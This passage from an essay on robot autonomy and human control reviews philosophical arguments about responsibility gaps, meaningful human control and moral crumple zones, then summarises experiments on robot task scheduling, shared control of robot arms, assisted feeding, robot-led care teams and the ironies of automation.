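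One objection is that the manufacturer and the care home chose to use a machine that they knew would sometimes fail. If one lift in 100,000 injures someone, they can predict that injuries will happen, but not during which lifts. Matthias answers that a statistic doesn't guarantee against errors, so it doesn't settle who is responsible for a particular one. He treats selling a machine without adequate warnings as a separate wrong.

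That answer narrows the gap to harm that happens even though everyone took reasonable care. Societies already live with harm of this kind. If a remotely controlled vehicle on Mars falls into a hole because of a sandstorm and a 20-minute signal delay, Matthias accepts that nobody is to blame and that society bears the cost. An insurance fund could compensate the injured resident in the same way. But the payment would not give her an explanation of what went wrong or make anyone responsible for preventing the next injury.

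Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, argued that in war such a gap is intolerable. He holds that respect for an enemy requires someone to be responsible for killing them. He then imagines an autonomous aircraft that knowingly bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender, and considers three candidates for blame:

- The programmers are not responsible if they disclosed the risk, or if the machine has learned to make choices that they could neither predict nor control.
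- The commander ordered the mission but did not control the choice of target.
- The machine can't be responsible, because responsibility implies that punishment is possible, and punishment requires something that can suffer.

Sparrow concludes that it is wrong to use autonomous weapons. He compares them to child soldiers, who are too autonomous for their commanders to control but have too little moral understanding to answer for what they do. Requiring a person to approve each attack would help for a time, but he expects armies to drop that requirement as combat speeds up and enemies target the radio links. Even a pilot who makes the final decision may depend on software to tell friend from foe.

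Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, replies that a military hierarchy already divides responsibility among people at different levels, and can do the same for a robot's actions. Another proposal is that a senior officer accept responsibility in advance. Sparrow's objection applies to both proposals, because an officer who takes the blame still didn't control the robot's choice, so punishing that officer may be unjust. Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, reject Sparrow's starting point. They think the crucial question is whether a weapon distributes risk fairly, and that responsibility is secondary. If robots killed far fewer civilians than soldiers do, banning them to ensure that someone could be blamed for every death would lead to more civilian deaths.

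Sparrow's premise is most plausible for deliberate killing. Care homes don't use lifting robots to hurt residents, so his argument gives them much less reason than it gives armies to avoid autonomous machines.

### Meaningful human control

Campaigners and diplomats tried to close the gap with the principle of "meaningful human control" over weapons, but they did not agree on what it meant. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposes two necessary conditions for such control and suggests extending them to cars and healthcare robots. It starts from the theory of the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza that people are morally responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own.

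The first condition, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the facts that bear on those reasons. The lifting robot meets this condition only if it would stop when a resident was in pain and carry on when she wasn't. A good record so far doesn't prove that it would. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of software that distinguished wolves from huskies correctly, but did so by detecting snow in the background, so it would have mistaken a husky in the snow for a wolf. A lifting robot that has learned to recognise pain only from cries would fail a resident who can't speak.

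The second condition, tracing, requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold that person to account for its effects. Suppose the engineers know that the robot can't recognise pain but assume that the carers will watch for it. The carers accept that they are responsible but believe that the robot recognises pain. Nobody has both kinds of understanding, so the condition fails, even though everyone means well. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same failure between programmers and military commanders.

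On this account, having a person at the controls is neither sufficient nor always necessary for meaningful human control. Someone who presses a button whenever a light comes on has too little information to exercise such control. The people who planned the system and its surroundings can also provide control without an operator. For example, if self-driving cars couldn't deal safely with cyclists, a city could give the cars their own lanes. Meaningful human control therefore allows a robot considerable autonomy, unlike absolute human control.

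The difficulty is deciding whose reasons the robot should track. A robot might keep a resident in her chair because the manager wants to prevent falls, even though she wants to walk to the window. It would then be tracking the manager's reasons and ignoring hers. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven concede that people can have meaningful control of a system and use it for bad ends, and that deciding which reasons are relevant is a further moral question. A theory of control can reasonably leave that question open, but a robot can then satisfy both conditions while the person it restrains has no say.

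### Robots as tools

In *Robots Should Be Slaves*, Bryson (2010) argues that humans should have authority over robots because people design and own them and determine their goals, either directly or by choosing how the robots learn. By "slaves" she means servants that people own, and she explicitly rejects owning people. She says that if people treat a robot as a moral agent, the organisation behind it can avoid blame. For example, when an early train fails to stop at an unstaffed station, nobody apologises or finds the passengers a taxi, because the company has reduced its responsibility to what its machines can do. She concludes that robots should remain tools and that humans should bear all the responsibility.

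Bryson and Matthias disagree about whether indirect control is enough for responsibility. Bryson traces everything a robot does back to a human decision, however indirectly. Matthias thinks nobody is responsible for a particular action that nobody could have foreseen. Bryson's view fits companies better because they can test a product, restrict what it learns and withdraw it, while Matthias's fits the individual programmer or carer, who can do few of these things.

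Prescott objects in *robots are not just tools* that a robot can be a tool and also something else, such as a companion. A care home resident who strokes a robot animal every evening relates to it differently than to a hoist. Bryson accepts that people become attached to machines and that some isolated people may benefit, but she wants designers to ensure that nobody owes a robot anything. She wants them to back up its memory, make its body replaceable and avoid a human shape where they can, so that no one hesitates between saving a person and saving a robot from a fire. In *clones should not be slaves*, Bryson (2015) adds that nobody should own a being with moral claims of its own, so manufacturers, who own what they make, shouldn't make one.

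Under her argument, authority belongs to people in general and to owners in particular. In the care home, the company owns the robot, so treating it as a tool doesn't by itself give the carer or the resident any control over it.

### Blame without control

A carer with little control over an automated system may still get the blame when it fails. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) calls a person in this position a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology's reputation, because the nearest operator takes the blame.

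One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that the automatic safety system had started, because they thought there was too much water. They had no direct gauge for the cooling water and had to infer its level from another tank, which stayed full. Managers had also ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe. Newspapers nevertheless put "human error" in their headlines, meaning the operators' errors and not those of designers or managers.

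Her second case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. After ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots failed to recover from a stall. American news reports emphasised the pilots' confusion. Airbus already knew these sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but not yet on this aircraft. Elish also points to a US rule that makes the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, however much of the flying the software does.

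Elish acknowledges that the operators and pilots made serious mistakes and that the pilots had enough information to react. She claims that their share of the blame exceeded their share of control, which is harder to establish than that they took some blame unfairly. A few famous accidents can't show how often this happens. In a counterexample Elish herself gives, the Therac-25 radiation machine gave massive overdoses in six known accidents during the 1980s, and the press blamed the computer. The technicians had no way to see the fault, and investigators had spent months on the causes by the time the public heard about the problem. Elish expects crumple zones mainly where an accident becomes public at once and an operator is visibly in a position to act, as with the safety driver in Uber's fatal 2018 crash.

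A care home could easily create what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, where a person is blamed for a failure they had little control over. Suppose a single carer supervises five lifting robots, and one drops a resident while the carer is watching another robot. The log will record that the carer didn't press stop. She had the authority to override the robot but no realistic chance to use it. Elish's argument is strong against such nominal control. The employer can answer it by giving the carer fewer robots to supervise and better warnings, or by accepting the responsibility itself.

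### Complementing professionals

Supporters of collaboration want people to keep doing part of the work as well as supervising it. Pasquale's first law in *The New Laws of Robotics* is that robots and AI should complement professionals, not replace them. He argues that meaningful work matters to people's self-worth and to how communities govern themselves, so automation should help workers in jobs that are, or ought to be, fulfilling. He also said in an interview with Commonweal that professions at their best give labour power over a sector that capital or politicians would otherwise govern alone.

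Pasquale's rule also relies on a claim about what professionals do. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton once predicted that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years. In *Humanizing Automation* (2021), a review of Pasquale's book, Shneiderman answers that radiologists do much more than look for tumours. That defence weakens with each task that software learns, but the argument from meaning and power would apply even to a machine that did the whole job well.

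The rule could harm people who have no professional to turn to. Matthias describes a system that diagnoses lung cancer from biopsy images in rural areas without an experienced pathologist. Requiring an expert to check each result would defeat its purpose. Pasquale said on the Futures Podcast (*New Laws of Robotics w/ Frank Pasquale*) that he expected controversy because many people want the professions automated. He thinks robots could greatly expand access to medicine, and he opposes replacing people where the data and algorithms aren't good enough. But if a care home has nobody on duty at night, a resident who needs to get out of bed must choose between a robot and waiting until morning. In that case the rule is hard to defend unless it comes with money for night staff.

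The other main argument for collaboration is that sharing a task with a robot can preserve what makes work meaningful. Work can be meaningful because it serves a purpose, builds relationships, develops skill, earns recognition or leaves room for a person's own judgment. *What Makes Work Meaningful*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, stresses skill and argues that even manual labour can be richly meaningful. A carer who uses a lifting robot strains her back less and can talk to the resident during the lift, and she still judges when he is ready to move.

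Employers make similar promises. *Care Ethics and the Future of Work* quotes Walmart saying that a shelf-scanning robot leaves its staff with "less drudgery" and more satisfying jobs. Whether that happens depends on what the employer does with the time saved. The care home could let the carer spend it with residents, or give her twice as many residents to lift. Collaboration can also improve one person's job while making another's worse. In warehouses where a voice in a headset directs each step, pickers have less room for skill and judgment, while team leaders may gain time for coaching. Economists have linked robot adoption to workers having, on average, less meaning and autonomy in their jobs.

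### Colleague, teammate or tool

A robot that shares the work might also count as a colleague. According to The Ethics Blog (2020), the philosophers Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids set out criteria for a good colleague and concluded that a robot can meet many of them through its behaviour. They argued that an inner life matters a great deal in a friend or lover but much less in a colleague, who mainly has to work well with others.

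*Rethinking Remote Work, Automated Technologies, Meaningful Work and the Future of Work* presents a stricter test from Monika Betzler and Jörg Löschke, in which colleagues have equal status, do the same kind of work and share a purpose or institution. The lifting robot does some of the same work as the carer, but it is the care home's property, so it does not have equal status. This reading may be too strict, because it would mean that a senior lecturer and a doctoral candidate cannot be colleagues, and it would probably exclude a nurse and a care assistant too.

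A better reason for doubt is that colleagues help each other in ways that go beyond the task. They notice when someone is exhausted, defend each other to the manager and admit their share of a mistake. A robot can produce the right words, but it has nothing at stake, and it may displace a colleague who does. If two carers used to lift a resident together and one now does it with a robot, she has lost the person she talked to at work, however well the robot behaves.

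Researchers are similarly divided over whether to call robots "teammates." Victoria Groom and Clifford Nass (2007), in *Can robots be teammates?*, argued that robots lack the humanlike mental models and sense of self that people need to see in a teammate before they trust it. They recommended designing robots to complement people instead of imitating human team members. Shneiderman also rejects the word, while Lyons and colleagues accept it where people experience the machine as a teammate.

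These positions are partly compatible, since a soldier can feel loyal to a bomb-disposal robot that is nonetheless equipment. "Tool" is the safer word when deciding who is responsible for an injury, because a tool can't share the blame. The team metaphor is somewhat useful in designing the interaction because it reminds engineers that the person and the robot each need to predict what the other will do. It becomes harmful if it leads a carer to expect the robot to notice a resident's distress as a human partner would.

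### Replacing people

The case for substitution is strongest in dangerous work. Employers shouldn't expose people to serious risks when they can reasonably avoid doing so. If a robot can defuse a bomb as well as a person can, it is wrong to send the person. Even Pasquale accepts this, and extends it to degrading work, provided the workers receive fair compensation and help moving to other roles. He thinks robotic meatcutters make sense but robotic day care should give people pause.

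People agree more easily on which tasks are dangerous than on which are degrading. Someone who has never worked in a care home may think it degrading to help a resident use the toilet. The carer may regard it as a skilled act of kindness, and the resident may prefer a machine because it can't see her embarrassment. Engineers and managers can measure back injuries, but they can only find out whether a task is degrading by asking the people involved.

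In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), John Danaher welcomes the end of paid work. He argues that paid work is bad for many people in ways that they can't fix by changing jobs, because it is often insecure, divides rewards unfairly and gives employers power over their lives. He thinks people could flourish without it, so a society that can automate work should want to. The idea has a precedent in Aristotle, who thought that a good life required freedom from labour.

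Loss of income is the most urgent problem, though not the deepest. A government could tax robot owners and pay everyone a basic income. But people who are no longer needed at work can't strike, so they have less power to demand such a payment or keep it. Pasquale's point about professions and power is therefore a challenge to Danaher as well.

Social standing is harder to replace than income, because money doesn't provide recognition. If nobody had a job, unemployment might carry no stigma, and people could earn respect as neighbours, musicians or parents. This defence of substitution works only if nearly everyone stops working. A carer who loses her job to a robot while her friends still go to work loses standing without gaining the leisured society meant to make up for it.

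Danaher takes seriously the concern that if machines cure diseases and build bridges, people will lose the sense of achievement that comes from doing so themselves. He answers that games and other freely chosen pursuits still demand skill and effort. Playing a difficult game well can be an achievement, but it doesn't meet anyone's need, and many people want to be useful as well as skilled. Unpaid care could satisfy that wish, as when a son looks after his mother. Danaher's case is therefore more convincing for a society that abolishes the need for jobs than for one that automates all care.

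### Three robots in a care home

In *Granny and the robots* (2012), Noel and Amanda Sharkey list the main worries about robots in the care of older people: less human contact, feeling treated as an object, deception, infantilisation, and loss of control, privacy and personal liberty. They also saw benefits, such as greater mobility, and asked when an older person should be in charge of the robot. The balance of benefits and harms differs between the three robots.

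| Robot | Dignity | Contact | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifting robot with a carer | Better if the resident sets the pace; worse if it moves her like cargo | The carer stays, unless the home cuts staff | Greater if she can call it when she wants to get up |
| Companion robot | At risk if staff encourage her to think that it is alive | May start conversations, or give relatives an excuse to visit less | Little direct effect |
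| Robot replacing a carer | More privacy for intimate tasks, but nobody who recognises her as a person | Lost during washing, dressing and meals | Greater if it obeys her; less if it enforces a routine |

Companion robots raise the question of deception most sharply. Pasquale's second law, that robots should not counterfeit humanity, doesn't directly forbid a robot seal, which counterfeits an animal. A resident who knows that the seal is a machine and enjoys it anyway isn't deceived, any more than a reader is by a novel. But a resident with advanced dementia may be unable to keep that knowledge in mind. The robot can still be defended because it comforts her, but that comfort has to be weighed against what staff would otherwise do with her in that time. The robot probably does her some good if she would otherwise have been alone, but probably doesn't if it replaces a visit.

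In *Robot carers, ethics, and older people*, Tom Sorell and Heather Draper (2014) put the older person's autonomy first. They are concerned with people who can still make their own decisions, especially those living alone, and they think a robot generally shouldn't force such a person to be safe. That counts against the robot that keeps a resident in her chair, and also against relatives or professionals who would forbid a robot she wants. Some people would rather be washed by a machine than by a stranger, and a general defence of human contact gives too little weight to that preference.

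Shannon Vallor (2011) argues in *Carebots and Caregivers* that people develop empathy and other moral abilities partly by looking after others, so they lose something if machines do it for them. A carer with an injured back and forty residents has little opportunity to develop empathy, so this argument doesn't justify keeping anyone in exhausting work. It favours a robot that helps her lift residents over one that replaces her, because the first removes the strain and preserves her relationship with them.

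Respect for the resident's choice also limits how far substitution can go. She can choose a person over a robot only while the home employs enough carers to provide one. Once the home has replaced its carers, she may still be able to tell the robot to stop, but nobody will be there to take over.

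## Experiments on how much control people want and use

Arguments about dignity and meaningful work often assume that people want to make decisions for themselves. Experimenters have tested this by giving people different amounts of control over a robot and asking which they prefer, or by letting them set the amount. How much control people want depends heavily on what they would be controlling. In an early experiment, most people were happy for a robot to assign their work. People who eat with a robot's help are more divided, and some want to decide exactly when and how the fork approaches.

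### A robot that assigns the work

Gombolay, Gutierrez and colleagues, in *Decision-Making Authority, Team Efficiency and Human Worker Satisfaction in Mixed Human-Robot Teams*, studied task allocation in a mock factory with 24 volunteers. They published the first experiment in 2014 and added a second in 2015. Each volunteer worked with a PR2, a wheeled robot with two arms, and with a human assistant played by one of the experimenters. The team had to build a Lego model from eight kits. Each kit took two steps, fetching and checking the parts and then assembling them. The two people could do both steps, but the robot could only fetch, and it took two minutes per kit, considerably longer than the average person. Only one team member at a time could use each of the two fetching stations, and the team had to finish each kit within ten minutes of starting it. These rules made it hard to divide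 the sixteen steps well.

Every volunteer tried three arrangements, in varying order. In one, the robot assigned all the tasks. In another, the volunteer chose their own tasks and the robot divided up the rest. In the third, the volunteer assigned everything. The robot used Tercio, an algorithm that quickly finds near-optimal schedules. The table gives average times in seconds.

| Who assigned the tasks | Assigning | Assembly | Total |
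|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | 30 | 520 | 550 |
| Volunteer and robot | 108 | 564 | 672 |
| Volunteer | 315 | 582 | 897 |

Compared with the volunteers, the robot saved 285 seconds on assigning the tasks but only 62 on assembly. The volunteers wrote their assignments on blank paper and planned for the whole team only once, so planning software or practice would probably have narrowed the first gap. Assembly time is a better measure of how good the schedules were. The robot's assignments made assembly about 11% faster, which is useful but a much smaller gain than the difference in total time suggests.

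The volunteers were most willing to work with the robot again if it assigned all the tasks, and least willing if they had to assign everything themselves. The researchers had expected them to like partial control best. The volunteers also rated the team's performance and collaboration highest when the robot was in charge. Nobody had told them how long they had taken, although they would have noticed spending five minutes on planning.

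Their comments varied more than the averages did. One volunteer who favoured the robot had found planning for three team members a headache, and another liked that a leader's ego could not influence the schedule. Someone who preferred to share the decision found some tasks more fun than others and would have accepted a slightly slower team. A volunteer who wanted people to assign the work wrote, "There is something soul-sucking about taking the thinking away from the workers." Others proposed letting the robot assign the tasks but allowing a person to override it when bored or overwhelmed, an option the experiment did not include.

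The volunteers also used their authority in ways the researchers hadn't anticipated. The robot gave them an average of 352 seconds of work, but they gave themselves about 400, whether they assigned everyone's tasks or only their own. Gombolay and Shah (2014), in *Challenges in Collaborative Scheduling of Human-Robot Teams*, suggest that the volunteers may have distrusted their teammates' abilities, wanted to be generous or hoped to secure an important role. People who controlled only their own tasks tended to fetch the parts they would build with, which isolated them from the team, while those who controlled everyone's tasks relied more on their teammates. Partial control therefore probably made teamwork worse, since Gombolay and Shah found that separating human and robot work appeared to hurt the team's performance.

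### Preferring the robot or avoiding the planning

The first experiment can't show whether the volunteers liked having a robot in charge or just disliked planning. In the second experiment, a person replaced the robot, fetching at the robot's slow pace and pretending to work out the schedule with pen and paper. An experimenter secretly ran Tercio, so the schedules came from the same algorithm.

With a human co-leader, the arrangement mattered much less. Ratings differed significantly only for satisfaction with the team's performance and whether the team had worked as fast as possible, and both were most favourable when the co-leader assigned everything. Willingness to work with the co-leader again did not differ significantly between arrangements. If people had only wanted to avoid planning, they should have valued a human planner as much as a robot.

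One plausible explanation is that scheduling was the only thing the robot did better than its teammates. It couldn't build and was slow to fetch, so a volunteer who took over the scheduling was left with a poor assistant. People expect more of a human colleague. The volunteers felt that the human co-leader liked, appreciated and respected them more than the robot did. They also gave themselves less work when they shared the assigning with a person than when they shared it with the robot.

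Gombolay and colleagues recommend giving robots as much autonomy as possible in coordinating a team, which goes further than their evidence. Their volunteers were students and young professionals recruited around a university, and none of them stood to lose a job to the robot. Each took part in one 90-minute session. A factory worker who gets the same dull task from a robot every day for a year might care much more about choosing tasks. The researchers acknowledge these limits and call for longer studies with manufacturing workers.

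The scheduler also had unusually good information, because the experimenters had timed each volunteer on every kit beforehand, and it did not have to deal with broken parts or sick colleagues. Natarajan, Xue and Gombolay (2023) observe in *Mixed-Initiative Human-Robot Teaming under Suboptimality* that most earlier work assumes either the person or the machine acts near-optimally, while in real collaborations both may lack information or make biased decisions. People may no longer be willing to hand over scheduling after a few bad schedules.

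None of the arrangements gave the volunteer absolute control. Even when the volunteer assigned every task, the robot set the order, and its software prompted each person when to start. The experiment therefore compared different amounts of human control over one decision, who did which task, in work that a computer was already directing.

The more authority the robot had over the schedule, the less people knew about what their team was doing, a drawback that the ratings did not measure. Gombolay, Bair and colleagues (2017) found this in *Computational design of mixed-initiative human–robot teaming that considers human factors*, which repeated the Lego task with each volunteer in only one arrangement. Everyone had three minutes to study the schedule. After about 200 seconds of work, the experimenter stopped the team without warning and asked what each member was doing, had done and would do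 next, and who should take over if the robot became unavailable. Part of the reason for the result may be that writing out a plan helps people memorise it. Even so, the people who preferred to let the robot plan would have been the least prepared to replace it.

In another experiment in the same series, 14 of 18 participants preferred building to fetching. The robot followed each person's preference, ignored it or did the opposite. People were usually willing to give up their preferred tasks if this helped the team work smoothly. This fits the earlier finding that people care a great deal about efficiency in a short exercise whose stated goal is speed.

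It is unclear how far these results apply to the software that directs warehouse workers through a screen or headset. In his doctoral thesis, Gombolay (2017) found that people placed more appropriate trust in a scheduling algorithm when a physical robot presented it than when a computer did.

### Measuring the sense of agency

Preferences show which arrangement people would choose, but not whether they feel in control of what happens. Psychologists measure this feeling, called the sense of agency, in two main ways. They ask people to rate statements about their control, which records a conscious judgment, or to estimate the delay between an action, such as pressing a button, and its effect. People tend to perceive the delay as shorter when they caused the effect themselves. This phenomenon, called intentional binding, gives researchers evidence of a feeling that people may not be able to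 report.

One influential theory, the comparator model, holds that people compare the outcome they expected from an action with what happened, and that a noticeable mismatch weakens their sense of agency. A robot that corrects someone's steering creates such mismatches even when the correction helps. But more automation doesn't always reduce the sense of agency. Collier and colleagues cite several studies in which it increased, and others in which people felt less in control simply because they were doing a task with another person.

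In the researchers' own study, 24 people used a joystick to guide a robot arm to a small can. The researchers varied α, the robot's weight in the blend of commands, from 0 (the person steers alone) to 1 (the robot chooses the direction), without telling participants the setting. After a trial at each of five settings, participants rated four statements, including one that the arm had moved as if it were obeying their will.

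All four ratings fell as assistance increased, mainly in the middle of the range. They did not differ significantly between 0 and 0.25, or between 0.75 and 1. Performance improved with more assistance, as the arm took longer paths at the two lowest settings. Across 120 trials, path length and sense of agency had a correlation of 0.52, but the level of assistance affected both measures, so this does not show that a sense of control makes people steer badly. Some trials with a lot of assistance were exceptions to the trade-off between performance and ratings, with a path close to the shortest possible and the person's average rating still above neutral.

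Collier and colleagues want robots to monitor a person's sense of agency during a task, when stopping every few seconds to ask for ratings is impractical. They propose measuring the angle between the direction the person commands and the direction the arm moves. Larger angles went with lower agency ratings. But the angle is zero by definition when α is 0 and usually grows as α rises, so this result may largely repeat the finding about assistance. A more demanding test would check whether the angle predicts differences in ratings between people at the same α.

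### What people chose with a dial

In the second part of the study, participants controlled α themselves with a dial they could turn at any time. They picked up a thin water bottle or a golf ball balanced on a tee, and the researchers told them that speed did not matter.

In 53.6% of the 192 trials, the average setting was at or near 0.5. The dial started at 0.5, and in two-thirds of trials nobody turned it during the task. The researchers acknowledge that the starting position may have influenced the choice and that adjusting the dial may have been too distracting. The study is therefore better evidence that people tolerate shared control than that they prefer it. The result still matters for designers, because most users may keep whatever level of assistance the factory sets.

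The dial's average setting was around 1 (full assistance) in 20.3% of trials and exactly 0 (no assistance) in only 4.7%. Full assistance was about four times as common as none even though people felt least in control at the highest settings, so a lower sense of agency does not necessarily lead people to take control back.

Participants may have accepted full assistance partly because it left them with some control. With the dial at 1, the robot chose the arm's direction, but the person still set its speed with the joystick and could always stop it by letting go. They might have been less comfortable with an arm that kept moving by itself.

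Participants came from a university research pool, and most were under 31. Collier and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to disabled people who would use such an arm every day. Losing control of the arm may matter more to someone who needs it to eat and drink than to someone who can pick up a water bottle without help.

### Eating with a robot's help

Bhattacharjee, Gordon and colleagues (2020), in *Is More Autonomy Always Better?*, asked ten people with limited upper-body mobility to eat pieces of fruit from a fork held by a robot arm. In the least autonomous version, the person chose the food, how the fork would spear it, the angle at which it would approach the mouth and when it would approach. Each of the other versions automated one of the last three decisions. The robot made all the movements itself in every version, so even the least autonomous was far from teleoperation.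 One participant who owned a similar arm estimated that controlling it manually to bring a single piece of fruit to his mouth would take about 45 minutes, whereas the trials took a minute and a half on average.

The researchers also introduced deliberate errors, such as a failed attempt to pick up the food, and the robot then recovered by itself. On average, participants said they would tolerate errors about 30% of the time when the robot was picking up food and about 25% of the time when it was bringing food to the mouth. None of them saw a five-second delay as an error.

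Ratings did not differ significantly between levels of autonomy, either in person or among eight more people who watched videos. The researchers conclude that more autonomy is not always better. But with ten participants, the study could easily have missed a preference in either direction, and the result isn't evidence that people prefer to do more themselves. People with more severe limitations rated the robot higher across the versions, so their ratings don't show that they wanted more autonomy. The researchers suggest that people with milder limitations gave lower ratings because they expected better performance.

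The participants' comments add detail that the averages leave out. Two men did not want to steer the arm but still wanted a say at particular moments. One, who had very little movement, wanted to give a single command and have the robot decide everything else except its speed. The other wanted the robot to act on its own until something went wrong, and then to ask him what to do.

A longer comparison more clearly favours human control. Collier and colleagues describe a study by Kim and colleagues in which people with spinal cord injuries used a robot arm for three weeks, either by teleoperation or with full autonomy. Autonomy required significantly less effort, but final average satisfaction was higher with teleoperation. Collier and colleagues also cite a study in which users who could customise the blend of commands chose settings that performed worse than the best one, even after trying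 it. People evidently want more from such a machine than saved effort. But a difference in average satisfaction is weak evidence about what any one person would choose, and three weeks is short for a device that someone might use for years.

The most detailed evidence comes from people eating real meals. In *Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System*, Nanavati, Gordon and colleagues assumed that things would often go wrong and that users could fix many of the problems if they had enough control. The user runs the robot from a web app on their own device. They point to a piece of food in a camera image, and the robot works out how to spear it and carries it to their mouth. They can pause the arm at any moment, choose another step or steer it directly. The robot also stops moving toward the face if it meets a force of more than about 1 newton, roughly the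 weight of a small apple.

Five participants and one of the paper's co-authors, all of whom need help with eating, first used the robot for a meal in an office, a conference room or a cafeteria. They generally felt more independent with the robot than with a caregiver and more in control of what they ate and when. In this case, replacing a person with a machine gave the eater more authority. It also made the meal slower. A typical bite took between 1 minute and almost 2.5 minutes, compared with 18 to 30 seconds for people without disabilities. Researchers had to step in at least once during every meal, for example to move the plate or restart the software.

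The same co-author, who is paralysed from a spinal cord injury, then used the robot at home for ten meals over five days. Working on its own, the robot picked up at least 80% of the bites at five of the meals and brought at least 80% to his mouth at six. For the rest he combined autonomy with teleoperation. Sometimes he let the robot move the fork above the food, then paused it and speared the bite himself. When poor lighting made the face detection unreliable, he did not want the robot approaching his eyes on its own. Steering it all the way himself was tiring, so he adjusted the arm's resting position until he could bring the fork straight to his mouth by rotating a single joint with one button.

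He called eating his own way "weirdly empowering", even though it took three times as long. But when the researchers showed him how the software represents obstacles around the wheelchair and discussed letting him customise it, he told them to automate it completely. He had hoped to eat while working but found that the robot needed too much of his attention. His caregivers still prepared the food and would have to set up the robot, and he thought it reasonable that they might sometimes prefer to feed him themselves.

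These are the experiences of one man who helped design the system, with researchers present at every meal, so they can't show how most people would react. In practice, he rarely wanted full autonomy or full teleoperation for long, and he most valued being able to switch when the robot failed.

### Why people hand over a schedule but keep hold of the fork

The scheduling and feeding studies concern different layers of control. A bad schedule delays a Lego team by a minute or so, while a badly aimed fork can injure an eye. People can also correct a schedule before acting on it, but they have very little time to correct a movement close to the face. It is therefore reasonable for people to let a robot schedule their work but keep control over how it moves near their face.

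The two cases also differ in how much of the relevant information the robot has. Everyone on the Lego team wanted to finish quickly, and an algorithm can calculate which assignment is fastest. There is no similar measure for choosing and timing a bite of food, because only the eater knows whether they have finished chewing, want to say something first or would rather have the broccoli. The mathematical models give the robot more authority when its information is good and the person more when the robot's information is poor, and people's preferences in these two cases largely follow that rule.

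Effort complicates this explanation. Many volunteers were glad to give up the chore of assigning tasks on paper. But steering a fork through every movement is much harder work, and some people still chose to do it for at least part of a meal. They often kept small controls that took little effort to use, such as choosing when to start, setting the speed, or being able to stop and take over. Similarly, some Lego volunteers wanted to be able to override a schedule when they were bored or overwhelmed. Across both kinds of study, many people seem content to let a machine work out how to do something if they can decide when it happens and refuse the result.

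This is still a hypothesis, because the studies differ in participants, duration, and the robot's reliability and purpose, as well as in the layer of control. A fairer test would give the same people control over a schedule and over the robot's movements near their bodies, make both kinds of control equally easy to use, and let people use the robot for months.

### Patients and robot-led teams

Patients usually don't assign the work or steer the robot, but they may still care who is in charge. In *Cobotic service teams and power dynamics*, Shanks, Scott and colleagues (2024) ran six studies in healthcare settings, comparing teams led by a robot with a human assistant to teams led by a human with a robot assistant. People saw the robot as a less powerful leader, which made them more anxious and less inclined to use the service. In an earlier version by Shanks, Mende and colleagues (2021),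 which had four studies, two of them with live robots, people were willing to pay more to upgrade to an all-human team.

In the University of Groningen's *Human-robot service teams and power dynamics in healthcare*, co-author Jenny van Doorn says that people even preferred a human employee alone to a human with a robot, which surprised her. In one of the studies, a robot leader made people more anxious than a human leader did, but a robot assistant under a human leader had no significant effect through anxiety compared with an all-human team. This suggests the anxiety came more from the robot's authority than from its presence.

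Differences between the tasks help explain the contrast with the Lego volunteers, who let a robot tell them which kit to fetch. These participants had to imagine or experience a robot leading their medical care. The studies also measured ratings and intentions, and some recruited participants online, so they can't show how patients would behave after using a reliable robot several times. People objected less to a robot leader if they believed more strongly in hierarchy or received information about how well the robot performed.

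Letting people choose the robot also reduced their anxiety about being treated by it. The Academy of Marketing Science's *Why Who Leads a Human–Robot Team Matters* suggests that hospitals could let patients choose, for instance, the robot's colour or clothing. This might well calm someone before an examination, but it would give them no authority over the examination itself. A hospital that judged the arrangement only by how patients felt could make them feel more in control without giving them more control.

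## Experiments on people supervising automated systems

People who eat with a robot's help want to be able to stop it and take over. Many designers rely on this kind of supervisory control for safety. To prevent an accident, a supervisor must notice the problem, know what to do and have time to do it. Psychologists and engineers have tested all three.

### The ironies of automation

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, wrote mainly about process plants, where operators monitor continuous production from a control room. She argued that designers often see the operator as unreliable, so they automate everything they can and leave the operator with whatever they can't. The operator therefore has to handle abnormal situations, which demand more skill than routine ones, but gets less practice because the routine work has been automated.

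An experienced operator can move a process to a new level quickly and smoothly with few actions, while a beginner makes it swing above and below the target. Skills fade without use, so an expert who has only been watching may control the plant like a beginner. When the readings swing, this person can't easily tell whether a fault in the plant or their own correction caused it.

Operators also need to know what the plant is doing when they take over. Bainbridge notes that some operators of manually controlled plants arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to take over in seconds must act on far less information.

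Bainbridge cites experiments showing that after about half an hour, even highly motivated people can't keep their visual attention on a display where very little happens. An alarm can detect problems instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Asking operators to keep a log doesn't ensure they pay attention, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. And if a company installed the computer because it makes better or faster decisions than a person, the operator can't check those decisions as they happen.

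Bainbridge supported this argument with scattered studies and examples, including a plant where managers had to be present at night because the operators otherwise switched the plant to manual control. She also reported a concern that the first people to monitor automated plants were relying on skills they had learned through years of manual work, and that their successors would never acquire those skills.

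### Performance before and after a failure

The meta-analysis of 18 experiments behind the lumberjack effect tested part of this argument. It used a rank correlation, which is 1 if every increase in automation improves performance and −1 if every increase makes it worse. The correlation averaged 0.51 while the automation worked and −0.34 after it failed and people had to do the task manually. The second average comes from only nine experiments, three of which had a correlation of zero or almost zero.

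In one experiment, Li, Wickens and colleagues had people control a simulated robotic arm with different stages of the task automated. Increasing the automation improved routine performance and reduced workload more than in any other study, but it also caused the greatest loss of awareness.

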